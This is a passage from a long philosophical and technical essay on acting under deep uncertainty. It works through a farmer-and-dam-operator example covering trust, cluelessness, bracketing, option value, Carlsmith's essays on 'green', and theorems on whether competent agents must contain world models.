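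This creates a difficulty for Ngo's view. A child can judge its parents by years of being fed and cared for, and the farmer can check the operator's note against each year's harvest. A Bayesian can use a record like this too, so trust looks much like a credence based on a track record (though a patient enemy might send twenty true notes so that she believes a false twenty-first). Without a record, as with a single letter from a stranger, there is little basis for trust. Ngo's proposal is most distinctive between these extremes, when a source has earned trust on matters the agent can check and then says something about matters it can't, as in the note about the spring. Ngo doesn't yet have a rule for how trust carries over from one subject to another, such as whether a good record with water forecasts is any reason to believe someone about springs.

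### No theory yet

Ngo says he doesn't know how to define precisely what he means by trust. He expects a formal account of Knightian updating to build on existing work on imprecise beliefs, and to need a theory of how the boundaries within a mind form and work. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* uses adjusted credences, which are numbers. The relational stance is meant to cover more than those credences do, but it doesn't yet give the farmer a number for how far to trust the operator.

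The nearest formal work, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), covers the narrower question of when an agent will keep its properties as it changes over time, which requires it to trust its later versions. Löb's theorem, the result that leads the proof-searching agent to take the five-dollar bill, was an obstacle for earlier researchers, who studied agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. But an agent knows far more about its own successor than the farmer knows about the operator. In a description of his research programme, Demski asks when one learner with limited computing power should come to trust another, and writes that "fundamental unknowns" remain about how one agent can trust another.

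It is hard to say how much the lack of a theory should count against the proposal. A commenter who works on agent foundations told Ngo that fixed-point decision theory has nothing comparable to the optimality results researchers hope to prove for agents built on logical induction, and that reasonable-sounding ideas very often turn out to have glaring problems once someone states them precisely. Ngo replied that such results would be nice to have but didn't feel crucial to him, perhaps because he was newer to the field and had seen fewer promising theories fail. Infra-Bayesianism is an example of what precision can bring, because the farmer can use its regret bounds to work out how much she can lose by being wrong. The relational stance has no such bound, so two farmers with the same twenty years of notes could trust the operator by very different amounts without breaking any rule Ngo has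 stated.

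## Leave it out of the decision, or leave it alone

A farmer who can't settle how far to trust the operator might stop thinking about him and choose her field on grounds she does understand. She might also decide never to meddle with the dam, because she doesn't know what meddling would do. These policies can lead to opposite acts, though both sound modest and people often take them for the same advice. Suppose she could drain a marsh above the farm and grow crops there, but has no idea what else the marsh does. She would drain it for the crop if she left its unknown effects out of the decision, but keep it if her policy was to leave alone what she doesn't understand.

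### What is up to us

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy in Greece around the year 100, divided everything into what is up to us, such as our judgments, desires and choices, and what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputations. He argued that people who set their hearts on property or reputation put themselves in the power of anyone who can take it away, whereas nobody can thwart a person who wants only to judge and choose well.

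He didn't mean that people should be careless about results. In the *Discourses*, he describes preparing for a sea voyage by choosing the captain, the crew and the day of sailing. If a storm then blows up, he has done his part, and the ship is the captain's business. He also quotes an older Stoic, Chrysippus, who said that as long as he couldn't foresee what would happen, he would hold to whatever best helped him get the things that accord with nature, such as health. The farmer could likewise choose her seed and field with care, and then stop worrying about the operator.

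The usual objection is that influence comes in degrees. The farmer doesn't control her harvest, but weeding makes a good one more likely. William Irvine's modern defence of Stoicism, *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009), therefore adds a class of things that people partly control, such as the result of a tennis match. Irvine advises the player to aim at playing as well as she can, which is up to her, instead of at winning. But playing well means choosing shots that are likely to win, and she can't do that without thinking about her opponent. Likewise, the farmer can't plant well without some opinion about the operator. A person's own mind is also only partly up to her, as climbers find when they can't stop worrying about a rope they know is sound. Epictetus's division is more useful for deciding what to worry about after a choice than what to consider before it.

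### Consequences nobody can trace

Moral philosophers have a harder version of the problem, because many of them think a person should consider the effects of her acts on everyone, however distant. James Lenman argued in 2000 that nobody can do this. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman in a village he has raided. Sparing her seems good, but one of her remote descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act that affects who meets whom, and when, changes who is later born, and what those people do changes who is born after them. A person can therefore foresee only a tiny part of the effects of her acts.

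Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that some of these cases are harmless. Helping an old lady across the road might cause a delay that leads to the conception of a future tyrant, but not helping her might lead to one too. The helper has no reason to think either more likely, so she may treat the remote effects as cancelling out and help. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cases, there are real reasons to expect one act to have better remote effects, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, paying for mosquito nets saves children's lives and so may enlarge a population, which could speed economic growth or use up scarce resources. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so a donor can't assume that they cancel.

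Suppose that ploughing the low field changes the runoff that reaches a village downstream. A neighbour who knows soils expects the silt to enrich the gardens there, but a doctor fears it will foul the water, so the farmer's case is a complex one. To set aside uncertainty about the operator, suppose also that she estimates from her records a 0.2 chance of a release, which makes the low field worth 8 to her household and the high field 6. If the expected effect on the village ranges from −8 to +8 across the distributions in her credal set, the low field's total advantage over the high field ranges from −6 to +10. If she counts everyone equally, she can't say which field is better.

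DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone are nearly always in this position because of unawareness. They have not thought of some outcomes and can describe others only coarsely. "Humanity settles other planets", for instance, covers both wonderful and dreadful futures. In his view, an impartial person may prefer one act to another only if she has reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could survey all the outcomes in detail, would judge its total effects better. He thinks nobody has such a reason when the effects extend over the whole future. For example, someone who had never considered that a very powerful AI might pursue the wrong goals could favour building one quickly to protect humanity from other disasters. Considering that risk would reverse her view, and she cannot be sure that no further consideration would reverse it again.

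He also denies that the undiscovered effects cancel out. Discovering a new possibility should change someone's view of what those still undiscovered are like, and there is no reason to expect the result to be perfectly balanced.

Ngo has objected that ordinary decisions also involve coarse models and unforeseen outcomes, yet people aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing detail. He thinks this happens when we try to improve the whole future, but not when we buy a present for an old friend. The test is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly separate such cases, so someone working to prevent a flood ten years from now may not know whether her comparison fails. DiGiovanni also limits his conclusion to impartial benevolence, so honesty, compassion and care for one's family can still guide a person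 who has no idea what would be best for the universe.

### Bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to recover some guidance for the impartial altruist. She would choose by the effects she can judge and "bracket", or set aside, the others.

The simplest way to do this is to go through the people affected one at a time and drop everyone for whom it is unclear which act is better. This can go badly wrong. Suppose two hamlets, East and West, lie downstream, and the farmer has no idea which way the channel between them runs.

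| | Channel runs east | Channel runs west |
|---|---|---|
| Low field | Farmer 1, East 10, West 0 | Farmer 1, East 0, West 10 |
| High field | Farmer 0, East 0, West 20 | Farmer 0, East 20, West 0 |

She can't tell which field is better for East or which is better for West, so she leaves both hamlets out of her decision and plants the low field for her own gain of 1. But the high field produces 20 in total, compared with only 11 for the low field, whichever way the channel runs.

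Kollin and colleagues, the source of these numbers, therefore prefer to bracket by groups. The farmer looks for groups of people for which the comparison is clear, meaning that no two distributions in her credal set disagree about which act is better for the group as a whole. She ignores any group that is part of a larger one for which the comparison is also clear. If the same act is better for all the remaining groups, she chooses it. Otherwise she gets no verdict. She plants the high field in the case with two hamlets, because the comparison is clear for everybody together. With the single village, it is clear only for her own household, so she plants the low one.

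An objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden applies to any such rule. When neither act is clearly better for somebody, the reasons on the two sides aren't exactly balanced, so a small reason from elsewhere needn't settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since they propose that an unclear effect gives no reason either way. That is a fair defence, but it leaves the proposal resting mainly on the intuition that an altruist should buy the mosquito nets even though she can't foresee their effects on the distant future.

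The intuition is weaker in other cases. Suppose the farmer's evidence suggests that the runoff will harm the village, with an expected effect somewhere between −8 and −0.5. The low field is then better for her household but worse for the village, and the total is unclear, so bracketing gives no verdict. Now suppose she becomes slightly less sure, and the range ends at +0.5 instead. Because she is less sure, bracketing now leaves the village out of the decision and she should plant the low field, even though her evidence still points mostly towards harm.

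The same thing happens in the paper's main example. Kollin and colleagues compare a charity that provides mosquito nets, worth 10 to a child it saves, with one that grants a sick child a wish worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that they run out is 0.3 after the wish and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after the nets. The paper concludes that future generations drop out and the nets win. But with these figures, the nets are never better than the wish for future generations, and are worse whenever the chance is above 0.3. That is a clear comparison by the paper's own definition, so future generations should not drop out. The nets are better for the two children taken together, but the wish is better for the sick child and future generations taken together, so there is no verdict. Starting the range at 0.2 would make the nets win as intended, but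 it would also make the donor less certain about the nets' effects.

The verdict also depends on how the farmer groups the people affected. Suppose some villagers depend on the wells and others on the gardens. Ploughing the low field is certain to muddy the wells, a loss of 3 for their users, and its expected effect on the gardeners is anywhere from −5 to +11. The total for the village is still between −8 and +8. If she treats the village as one unit, she leaves it out of the decision and plants the low field for her gain of 2. If she counts the well users separately, they stay in the calculation and their loss of 3 outweighs her gain, so she plants the high field, although no fact about the runoff has changed.

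Kollin and colleagues suggest using very small units, such as short episodes in people's lives or small regions of space and time, which would favour counting the well users separately. Episodes are a problem when an act affects who is born, because some people then exist after one choice but not the other, and some economists think it is meaningless to ask which choice is better for them. Regions avoid this difficulty, but it is hard to see why the region a benefit falls in should matter morally.

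### Ignoring an effect without assuming that it cancels

Bracketing differs from assuming that the unknown good and harm cancel out. The two often give the same answer in a choice between two acts, but they may not in a choice among three, as another of the paper's examples shows when applied to the farm.

| | Her household | Village, if channel runs east | Village, if channel runs west |
|---|---|---|---|
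| Low field | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| High field | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Plant nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Again, she has no idea which way the channel runs. When she compares the low field with the high one, she can't tell which is better for the village, so she sets the village aside and prefers the low field. For the same reason, she prefers the high field to planting nothing. But planting nothing is better for the village than planting the low field, by 8 or 10, which outweighs her own loss of 2. So she prefers low to high, high to nothing, and nothing to low.

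She can't have been assuming that the effects on the village cancel out. If the low field were as good for the village as the high field, and the high field were as good as planting nothing, then the low field would be as good for the village as planting nothing, and she knows it isn't.

Someone whose preferences form a cycle can be exploited. Suppose a farmer prefers planting the low field to planting the high field, planting the high field to planting nothing, and planting nothing to planting the low field. She plans to plant the low field, and a contractor offers to bind her to that plan for a small fee. If she refuses, she can commit to the high field, and if she refuses that too, she can still choose between the low field and nothing. She foresees that she would choose nothing at that last step, so she would commit to the high field to avoid it. But she prefers the low field to the high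 field even after the fee, so she pays the contractor to bind her to a plan she could have carried out for free.

Kollin and colleagues answer that she should judge whole plans, first discarding any that is clearly worse in total than another she would be willing to carry out. Planting nothing is clearly better in total than paying the fee, so she refuses the contractor and then commits to the high field. They argue that nobody can exploit an agent who chooses this way. They are less confident about cases in which she could learn something first. A Bayesian who thought the runoff equally likely to help or harm the village would pay to find out which, but a farmer who has left the village out of her decision may see too little reason to find out.

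The paper concludes that, in practice, altruists should generally favour immediate benefits over attempts to shape the far future, because they are usually more clueless about the far future. Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend the opposite priority, have written that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines their case. Kollin and colleagues think the two underestimate how often good intentions backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Bracketing can also narrow a person's concern much further than either side intends. The farmer usually knows best how her acts affect her own household, so a rule meant for impartial people may often leave her looking after herself.

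### Keeping the marsh

Under bracketing, the farmer drains the marsh, because the crop is the only effect she can judge. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason to hold back that applies even if she doesn't believe the marsh does any good. They showed that developing a wild area that nobody could later restore has a hidden downside if people expect to learn more about the area's value.

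Suppose a drained marsh yields a crop worth 6 a season. Left alone, the marsh is worth 10 a season if it feeds the spring that waters her high field, and nothing if it doesn't. She thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and will find out which is true at the end of the first season if she hasn't drained the marsh. She is planning for two seasons.

| Plan | First season | Second season | Total |
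|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Never drain it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Keep it, then decide | 5 | 8 | 13 |

If she compares only draining the marsh with keeping it for good, she drains it. But if she waits, she can keep it in the second season if it turns out to be worth 10 and drain it for 6 if it doesn't, which averages 8. Waiting loses her 1 in the first season and gains her 2 in the second. Arrow and Fisher called this gain of 2 quasi-option value. It arises because she can still act on the later news, which would be useless to her if she had already drained the marsh. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses plain averages.

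If the chance that she will learn what the marsh does is *r*, waiting is worth 11 + 2*r*, which is more than the 12 from draining now only when *r* is above one half. So the argument supports leaving something alone when she expects to understand it better soon. If she would never learn what the marsh does, she should drain it now. The argument also fails for a family that would starve without the extra crop in the first season, because it would lose its options by waiting, and that loss is as irreversible as draining the marsh.

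### Respect, attunement and deep atheism

In that calculation, the marsh matters only for what it might be worth to her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks restraint involves more than this. In *On Green* (2024), one of a series of essays about control and the future of AI, he classifies temperaments by color, using a scheme from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. White stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is harder to sum up, but he associates it with nature, tradition, humility and a willingness to receive rather than act.

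One of his models is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off. Students of magic in the novel learn that "you must not change one thing, one pebble, one grain of sand" until they know what good and evil will follow. If Lenman is right about distant consequences, nobody could obey this rule, because even sowing a seed would break it.

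People with other temperaments can explain much of green in their own terms. Someone who values knowledge will read it as a warning that ecosystems and traditions are more complicated than they look, so reformers should find out why a thing is there before removing it. Someone who values morality will read it as a reminder not to trample on other creatures, and someone who values power as advice not to waste effort on what she is too weak to change. Carlsmith accepts all three readings but thinks they leave out a respect that goes beyond observing others' rights and an enjoyment of letting things be that goes beyond tolerating them.

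In a companion essay, *On Attunement*, Carlsmith adds a kind of knowledge he calls attunement, a "meaning-laden receptivity to the world" in which a person's attention turns outwards and something strikes her as important. He takes an example from the novelist Zadie Smith, who hated Joni Mitchell's singing for years. One day she heard it in the car on the way to Tintern Abbey in Wales, walked around the ruin in the sunlight, and found herself humming. Afterwards the same songs moved her to tears. She had learned hardly any new facts about the music, but she now saw what was good about it.

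This matters for decision theory, which normally takes the agent's goals as given. In the marsh example, the farmer already knew what an outcome worth 10 was. She might instead spend a year beside the marsh and come to care about the herons, which she had never valued. If she drains the marsh first, she will never learn whether she would have cared about them. One could treat this as another reason to keep options open, but she would also need some way to tell when a change in what she wants is an improvement, since a man who takes up gambling also acquires new desires. Carlsmith says he trusts experiences of attunement more than other feelings, even though hunger and lust are often stronger. He admits that he has no settled explanation for this trust, and he expects that attunement may turn out to be some combination of knowledge and desire.

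The opposite attitude is a deep mistrust of nature. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith finds it above all in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. Like ordinary atheists, deep atheists don't believe in a perfectly good creator, but they also refuse to put their faith in nature, parents, traditions or intelligence as such. They point to wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and to old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out.

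Carlsmith thinks this attitude runs together two claims that need different support. One is that reality could be as bad as the evidence allows, and that wishing won't make it better. Anybody who wants the truth has to accept this. The other is that particular things, such as one's parents or one's civilisation, don't deserve trust, and that depends on how they have actually behaved. Someone who examined them carefully could find good reason to rely on them. Constant vigilance also takes effort, so the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify it.

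Carlsmith also has serious reservations about green. He thinks it often makes people too reverent towards the way things are and too modest in their hopes. It can make them accept the suffering of wild animals, and its defenders find it hard to explain why curing cancer is fine if curing death would interfere too much with nature. In *The Sword of the Good*, a story by Yudkowsky, wizards defend the balance of nature, and their enemy replies that they talk about balance only when they don't want to bother helping anyone. Carlsmith finds this reply forceful, but the story's ending makes him uneasy because the hero kills a wizard on request and lets a well-meaning stranger take unlimited power over the world without asking whether there was another way.

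One critic of *On Green* thought the attitude needed no place in decision theory. He suggested that people's capacity for affection evolved to bind them to their families, and that some people also feel this affection for trees or the universe. They are entitled to value what they like, but their affection is no evidence that the world will look after them. If respecting a forest had practical benefits, people should be able to find them through ordinary reasoning about means and ends.

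Others replied that ordinary reasoning often finds such benefits too late, so a general habit of respect can be prudent even when nobody can say how it helps in a particular case. One of them recalled that as an anxious child learning to swim, he fought to stay afloat and got a noseful of water, when he should have relaxed and let the water carry him. The story supports trust only because human bodies float, and a child who relaxed the same way under a waterfall might drown.

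A habit of respect also needs limits. In 1958, the Chinese government organised a campaign to kill sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also ate insects, and crop pests multiplied once the birds were gone. More respect for sparrows would have prevented this, but the same attitude towards smallpox would have protected a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Vaccination teams eradicated it in the 1970s, and hardly anyone regrets it.

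## Does acting well require a model?

Relying on simple rules and feedback makes sense only if an agent can do well in parts of the world it doesn't represent. Some theorists think this is impossible, because anything that reliably gets good results must contain a model of its surroundings, even if nobody put one there on purpose. If they are right, the farmer who adjusts her sluice each morning is modelling the leak without noticing, and relying on feedback only hides the problem of building good models.

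### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument for models comes from cybernetics. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that model-making is compulsory for anything that controls a complex system, including a brain. In their setting, a regulator gives a response *r* to each state *s* of the system, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator is successful if its outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

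H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) · log p(*z*), summed over all outcomes *z*

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread.

Conant and Ashby prove only that the simplest of the best regulators gives exactly one response to each state of the system. The best regulators are those that make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose one of them sometimes gave two different responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy further by slightly favoring the response that leads to the more common outcome, but the entropy was already as low as possible. So all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it could drop all but one of them without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby call this simplest regulator a model because its responses are the system's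 states "as seen through a mapping".

The farmer's drain shows why the name is tempting. Her best rule is not to lower the water when the river adds 0 or 1 centimetres, to lower it by 2 centimetres when the river adds 2 or 3, and to lower it by 4 when the river adds 4 or 5, so anyone who looks at the drain can tell roughly how high the river is.

But a regulator that responds the same way to every state also satisfies the theorem, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models*. For example, the high field yields 6 whether or not the operator releases water, so if a farmer always plants there, the entropy of her yield is zero. By the theorem's standard she is a model of the operator, although she would do the same if she had never heard of the dam.

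Entropy also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. With a perfect forecast, the farmer would harvest 10 in dry seasons and 6 in wet ones. She would never do worse than before, but her harvests would vary, so she would count as a worse regulator than a farmer who ignored the forecast.

Conant and Ashby were more careful in the body of the paper than in the title. They acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called these unnecessarily complex. They also remarked that one could make almost any claim of this kind true by adjusting the definition of "model". John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that their paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The theorem doesn't show that a regulator internally reconstructs the state of a system, which is what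 people usually take model-making to mean.

Wentworth proposed a repair in which an agent has to build a model because it can store only limited information. Suppose the farmer can keep only one number from all her records, and will find out later which of many bets on the operator she faces. She should keep the probability of a release, because she can use it to choose a side in any of the bets. If she knew the bet in advance, she could just write down "yes" or "no".

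### What a controller has to copy

Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels every disturbance of a certain kind must contain a part that could generate such disturbances. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version in the 1970s, for linear systems. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag describes the principle as a template for many theorems, each with its own technical conditions.

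A steady leak is a constant disturbance, and the simplest way to generate a constant is to store a number. The farmer's sluice setting is such a number, because it keeps its value when the shortfall is zero. When the leak widened by 1 every day, her rule left a permanent shortfall of 2. She could remove this by storing a second number, a daily increase, which she adds to her usual correction and raises by a tenth of each morning's shortfall. The shortfall would then die away, and the daily increase would settle at 1, the rate at which the leak is growing. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular cycle, she would need something that oscillates at the same rate.

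These stored numbers represent very little. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that the principle requires a copy of whatever generates the signals, while knowledge of the equipment serves other purposes, such as keeping the loop stable. The farmer's rule contains nothing about soil, pipes, or who might be taking the water. Sontag finds a similar mechanism in a mathematical model of the bacterium *E. coli*. When the concentration of a chemical outside the cell changes and stays changed, the activity of the cell's chemical receptors still returns to its usual level. This happens because the total amount of receptor keeps changing while the activity is off that level, so the total acts as a running sum of past errors. One can call the sum a model of constant signals, but it predicts nothing about where the chemical comes from.

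Even this modest conclusion depends on assumptions. Sontag points out that a system whose output is always zero cancels every disturbance without containing a copy of any of them. The high field is a similar case. Francis and Wonham excluded such cases by requiring the controller to keep working when the equipment changes, and Sontag excludes them by requiring the output to reflect sudden changes in the disturbance.

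Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one general version:

- The disturbances come from a source that the controller can't influence.
- Wherever the system starts, it eventually reaches its target and stays there.
- Once it is on target, the controller can run without looking at the results.
- On target, each state of the source goes with exactly one state of everything else.

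They find the last assumption hard to justify, and note that many controllers violate the assumption about running without looking. For example, if small random disturbances keep moving the water, the farmer has to keep checking it. The assumption about the source matters most for her dealings with the operator. If he changes his releases when he sees what she has planted, she is influencing the source, so this version of the principle doesn't apply to him.

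The principle also concerns perfect cancellation, which few agents need. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls an exact replica of the outside signals an unrealistic requirement. If the farmer can tolerate a ditch 2 centimetres too shallow, she doesn't need the second number. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) says the usual condition may be too strong for a controller that only has to reject disturbances and has no target signal to follow.

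### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. One of the robots he built this way had no central map. One layer of control kept it from bumping into things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places.

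Brooks's approach is attractive for an agent smaller than its world, because a map takes up memory, goes out of date and leaves things out. The farmer doesn't need to remember how deep her ditch is if she can go and look. But she can't look at next summer's releases, or at what would happen if she drained the marsh. The approach works best when the agent can look often enough to keep up with changes and its mistakes do little harm. For example, a robot that bumps into a chair can back away and try again.

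His robots also relied on knowledge their builder had put in, such as which way to turn when something is close. The farmer's sluice rule likewise depends on her knowing which way the handle works. Whether such knowledge counts as a model depends on how one defines "model".

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, chose a meaning of "model" broad enough to cover such cases. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment have a set of good joint states that they never leave once they enter it. They prove that an observer can interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. Roughly, each state of the agent corresponds to the environment states that can occur with it in that set.

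The farmer who always plants the high field also passes this test, with the belief that the operator may do anything. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial, and that it depends on how the observer views the agent, not just on the agent itself. Their theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Brooks's robots, but it also can't show that the farmer knows anything useful about the dam.

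### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a model more strictly. It must estimate, with limited error, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They prove that an outsider can recover such a model from the choices of any agent that is good at achieving a wide enough range of goals.

They assume a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and at least two actions. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, and never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is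 its failure rate. The agent doesn't have to be a Bayesian or make plans.

For example, suppose the low field floods with probability 0.3 each season, independently of other seasons. An observer who doesn't know this asks a skilled farmer to plant it ten times. At the start, the farmer must choose whether to win a prize if the field floods at most *r* times or if it floods more than *r* times.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* floods | Chance of more than *r* floods | Better choice |
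|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most |

A perfect farmer switches when *r* reaches 3, the median number of floods. The observer can then infer that the rate lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, although he has seen no floods and she has stated no probability. With a hundred plantings, she would switch at 30, and he could place the rate between about 0.296 and 0.306. He can repeat the procedure for every state, action and result until he has the whole model.

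A less competent farmer reveals less. If δ is 0.5, she may take the worse option whenever it is at least half as likely to win as the better one, which is the case when *r* is 2 or 3. Her switch could then come anywhere from 2 to 4. In general, if the true probability is P, the error in the recovered one is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a true probability of 0.3, the bound takes these values:

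| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that pursues goals a thousand steps deep must have accurate information about its world even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent. But the bound on its error is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. Suppose a dam bursts one season in a thousand. Over a hundred seasons, a farmer who thinks it never bursts and one who puts the chance at one in 150 would make the same choices at every *r*. A farmer can therefore be highly competent at goals of this depth without knowing much about rare disasters, even though they may be what she most needs to know about.

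Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. But the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result therefore seems to hold even when agents fail at some goals, at least in a very small world that the agent can see in full.

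An agent "contains" a model in this sense if its choices hold enough information to rebuild one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also count as containing a model.

### When one step is enough

The theorem has an exception for agents that pursue only goals their very next action must achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it is perfect at those goals, because it only has to know which action is best. For example, a farmer who wants to have some crop this year should plant the high field whatever the flood rate, so her choice is compatible with every rate from 0 to 1.

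Many of the examples that favour feedback resemble this exception or involve only one goal. The sluice rule responds to today's shortfall from a single target depth, and people who ran the simulated sugar factory learned to hold one level of output. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it applies only to agents that are competent at many goals that each take several steps. Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is "no model-free path to general agents" therefore doesn't extend to agents with such narrow tasks.

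The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small set of goals, but those goals are odd. Few farmers care whether a field floods more than three times in ten, and someone could farm very well without being good at such bets. The researchers think many other sets of goals would also work. Until someone identifies those sets, it is hard to say how much ordinary competence implies about whether an agent has a model.

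The assumptions also leave out much of what makes the operator difficult. The farmer can't see the operator's plans, and his habits may change. She also can't always get from one state to another, since she can't restore a drained marsh or recover from starvation. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about facts it can't observe.

### Agents that can't see everything

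Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes up that question, and also relaxes the standard of competence. The agent may choose at random, and its failure rate has to be low only on average over a set of test goals. He turns each test into a bet on whether something will happen. If its probability differs from one half by *m*, and the agent takes the wrong side with probability *w*, then

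failure rate = *w* · 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

For an event with a probability of 0.8, *m* is 0.3, and an agent that always bet the wrong way would have a failure rate of 0.75. So an agent with an average failure rate of 0.03 on such bets takes the wrong side at most 4 per cent of the time. Bets on events close to even odds are weak evidence, because a wrong choice barely raises the failure rate. Nayebi also requires the tests to include enough likely events and enough unlikely ones, so that an agent can't pass by always giving the same answer, as the farmer on the high field did under Conant and Ashby's theorem.

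When an agent can't see everything, it may need a memory. Suppose the river looks the same every spring, but the chance of a release is 0.1 after a wet year and 0.9 after a dry one. A farmer who remembers nothing has to bet the same way after both. If wet and dry years are equally common, her average failure rate is at least 0.44. Nayebi proves more generally that if two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent with a low enough failure rate must remember something that distinguishes them.

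This shows that she needs a memory, but not that her bets reveal the exact probabilities. She would bet on a release at 0.6 just as she would at 0.9. An observer can find the probability by offering her a choice between a bet on the release and lotteries with different known chances, and noting where she switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, his estimate would be within about 0.05. The betting argument for credences assumed that she had a single fair price for a ticket on a release. Nayebi's result supports a similar conclusion based on performance, since an agent that does well at every price must act as if it had a price close to the true probability.

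Even a perfect bettor couldn't learn everything about the operator. An indifferent operator might toss a coin each season and release water on heads. A watchful operator might do the same if the farmer plants the low field, but release water on tails if she plants the high one. The chance of a release is one half under either operator, whichever field she chooses, so bets on what will follow her choice can't distinguish them. But after a flood on the low field, planting the high field instead would have prevented the release under the watchful operator and not under the indifferent one. Nayebi uses an equivalent example to prove that the information his method recovers doesn't, in general, determine what would have happened otherwise.

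### Competence at what?

These later theorems all show that an agent that does well at enough tasks of a certain kind must have the information those tasks depend on. Nayebi stresses that the information required depends on the tasks, because no theorem can show that an agent must keep track of differences its goals never test. A farmer who only wants a modest harvest needs no information about the operator. If she also wants to use the low field in dry years, she needs to know something about when he releases water, and if she wants to sell tickets on releases at many prices, she needs to know how likely the releases are.

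The modellers are therefore right about agents with many long-term goals, though Brooks may still be right about agents with a few simple ones. The farmer can be both kinds of agent, with a detailed model of her fields and none of the dam. The theorems don't show how she should act toward the dam's operator while she can neither predict nor steer him, because they assume a competence she lacks. But they do give her a reason to choose her goals carefully. Richens and colleagues point out that where nobody can feasibly learn a model, nobody can guarantee success at a wide range of long-term goals. If she can't learn a model of the operator, she should prefer plans that succeed whatever he does.

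A theorem would settle more of the question if it gave the smallest memory an agent needs to keep its failure rate below some level, for a given world and set of goals. If this memory grew with the variety of the goals but hardly at all with the size of the world, a small agent could do well in a world that it mostly ignored. If it grew with the world as well, simple rules would fail once the world became complicated enough. Nayebi's bound gives some support to the first possibility, since the differences an agent has to remember depend on its tests, but the bound doesn't determine how many such differences there are. The theorem would also have to cover worlds with losses that an agent can't undo, where trial and error is no substitute for a model.

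An experiment with the sugar factory could test the same issue in people. Researchers could train managers to hold output at one level, then ask them to produce sequences of levels they had never practised. If the managers succeeded, they would probably have learned a model of the factory that they couldn't put into words. If they could hold only the familiar level, their skill would have depended on much less than such a model.

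## Is the unmodelled part hostile, indifferent or friendly?

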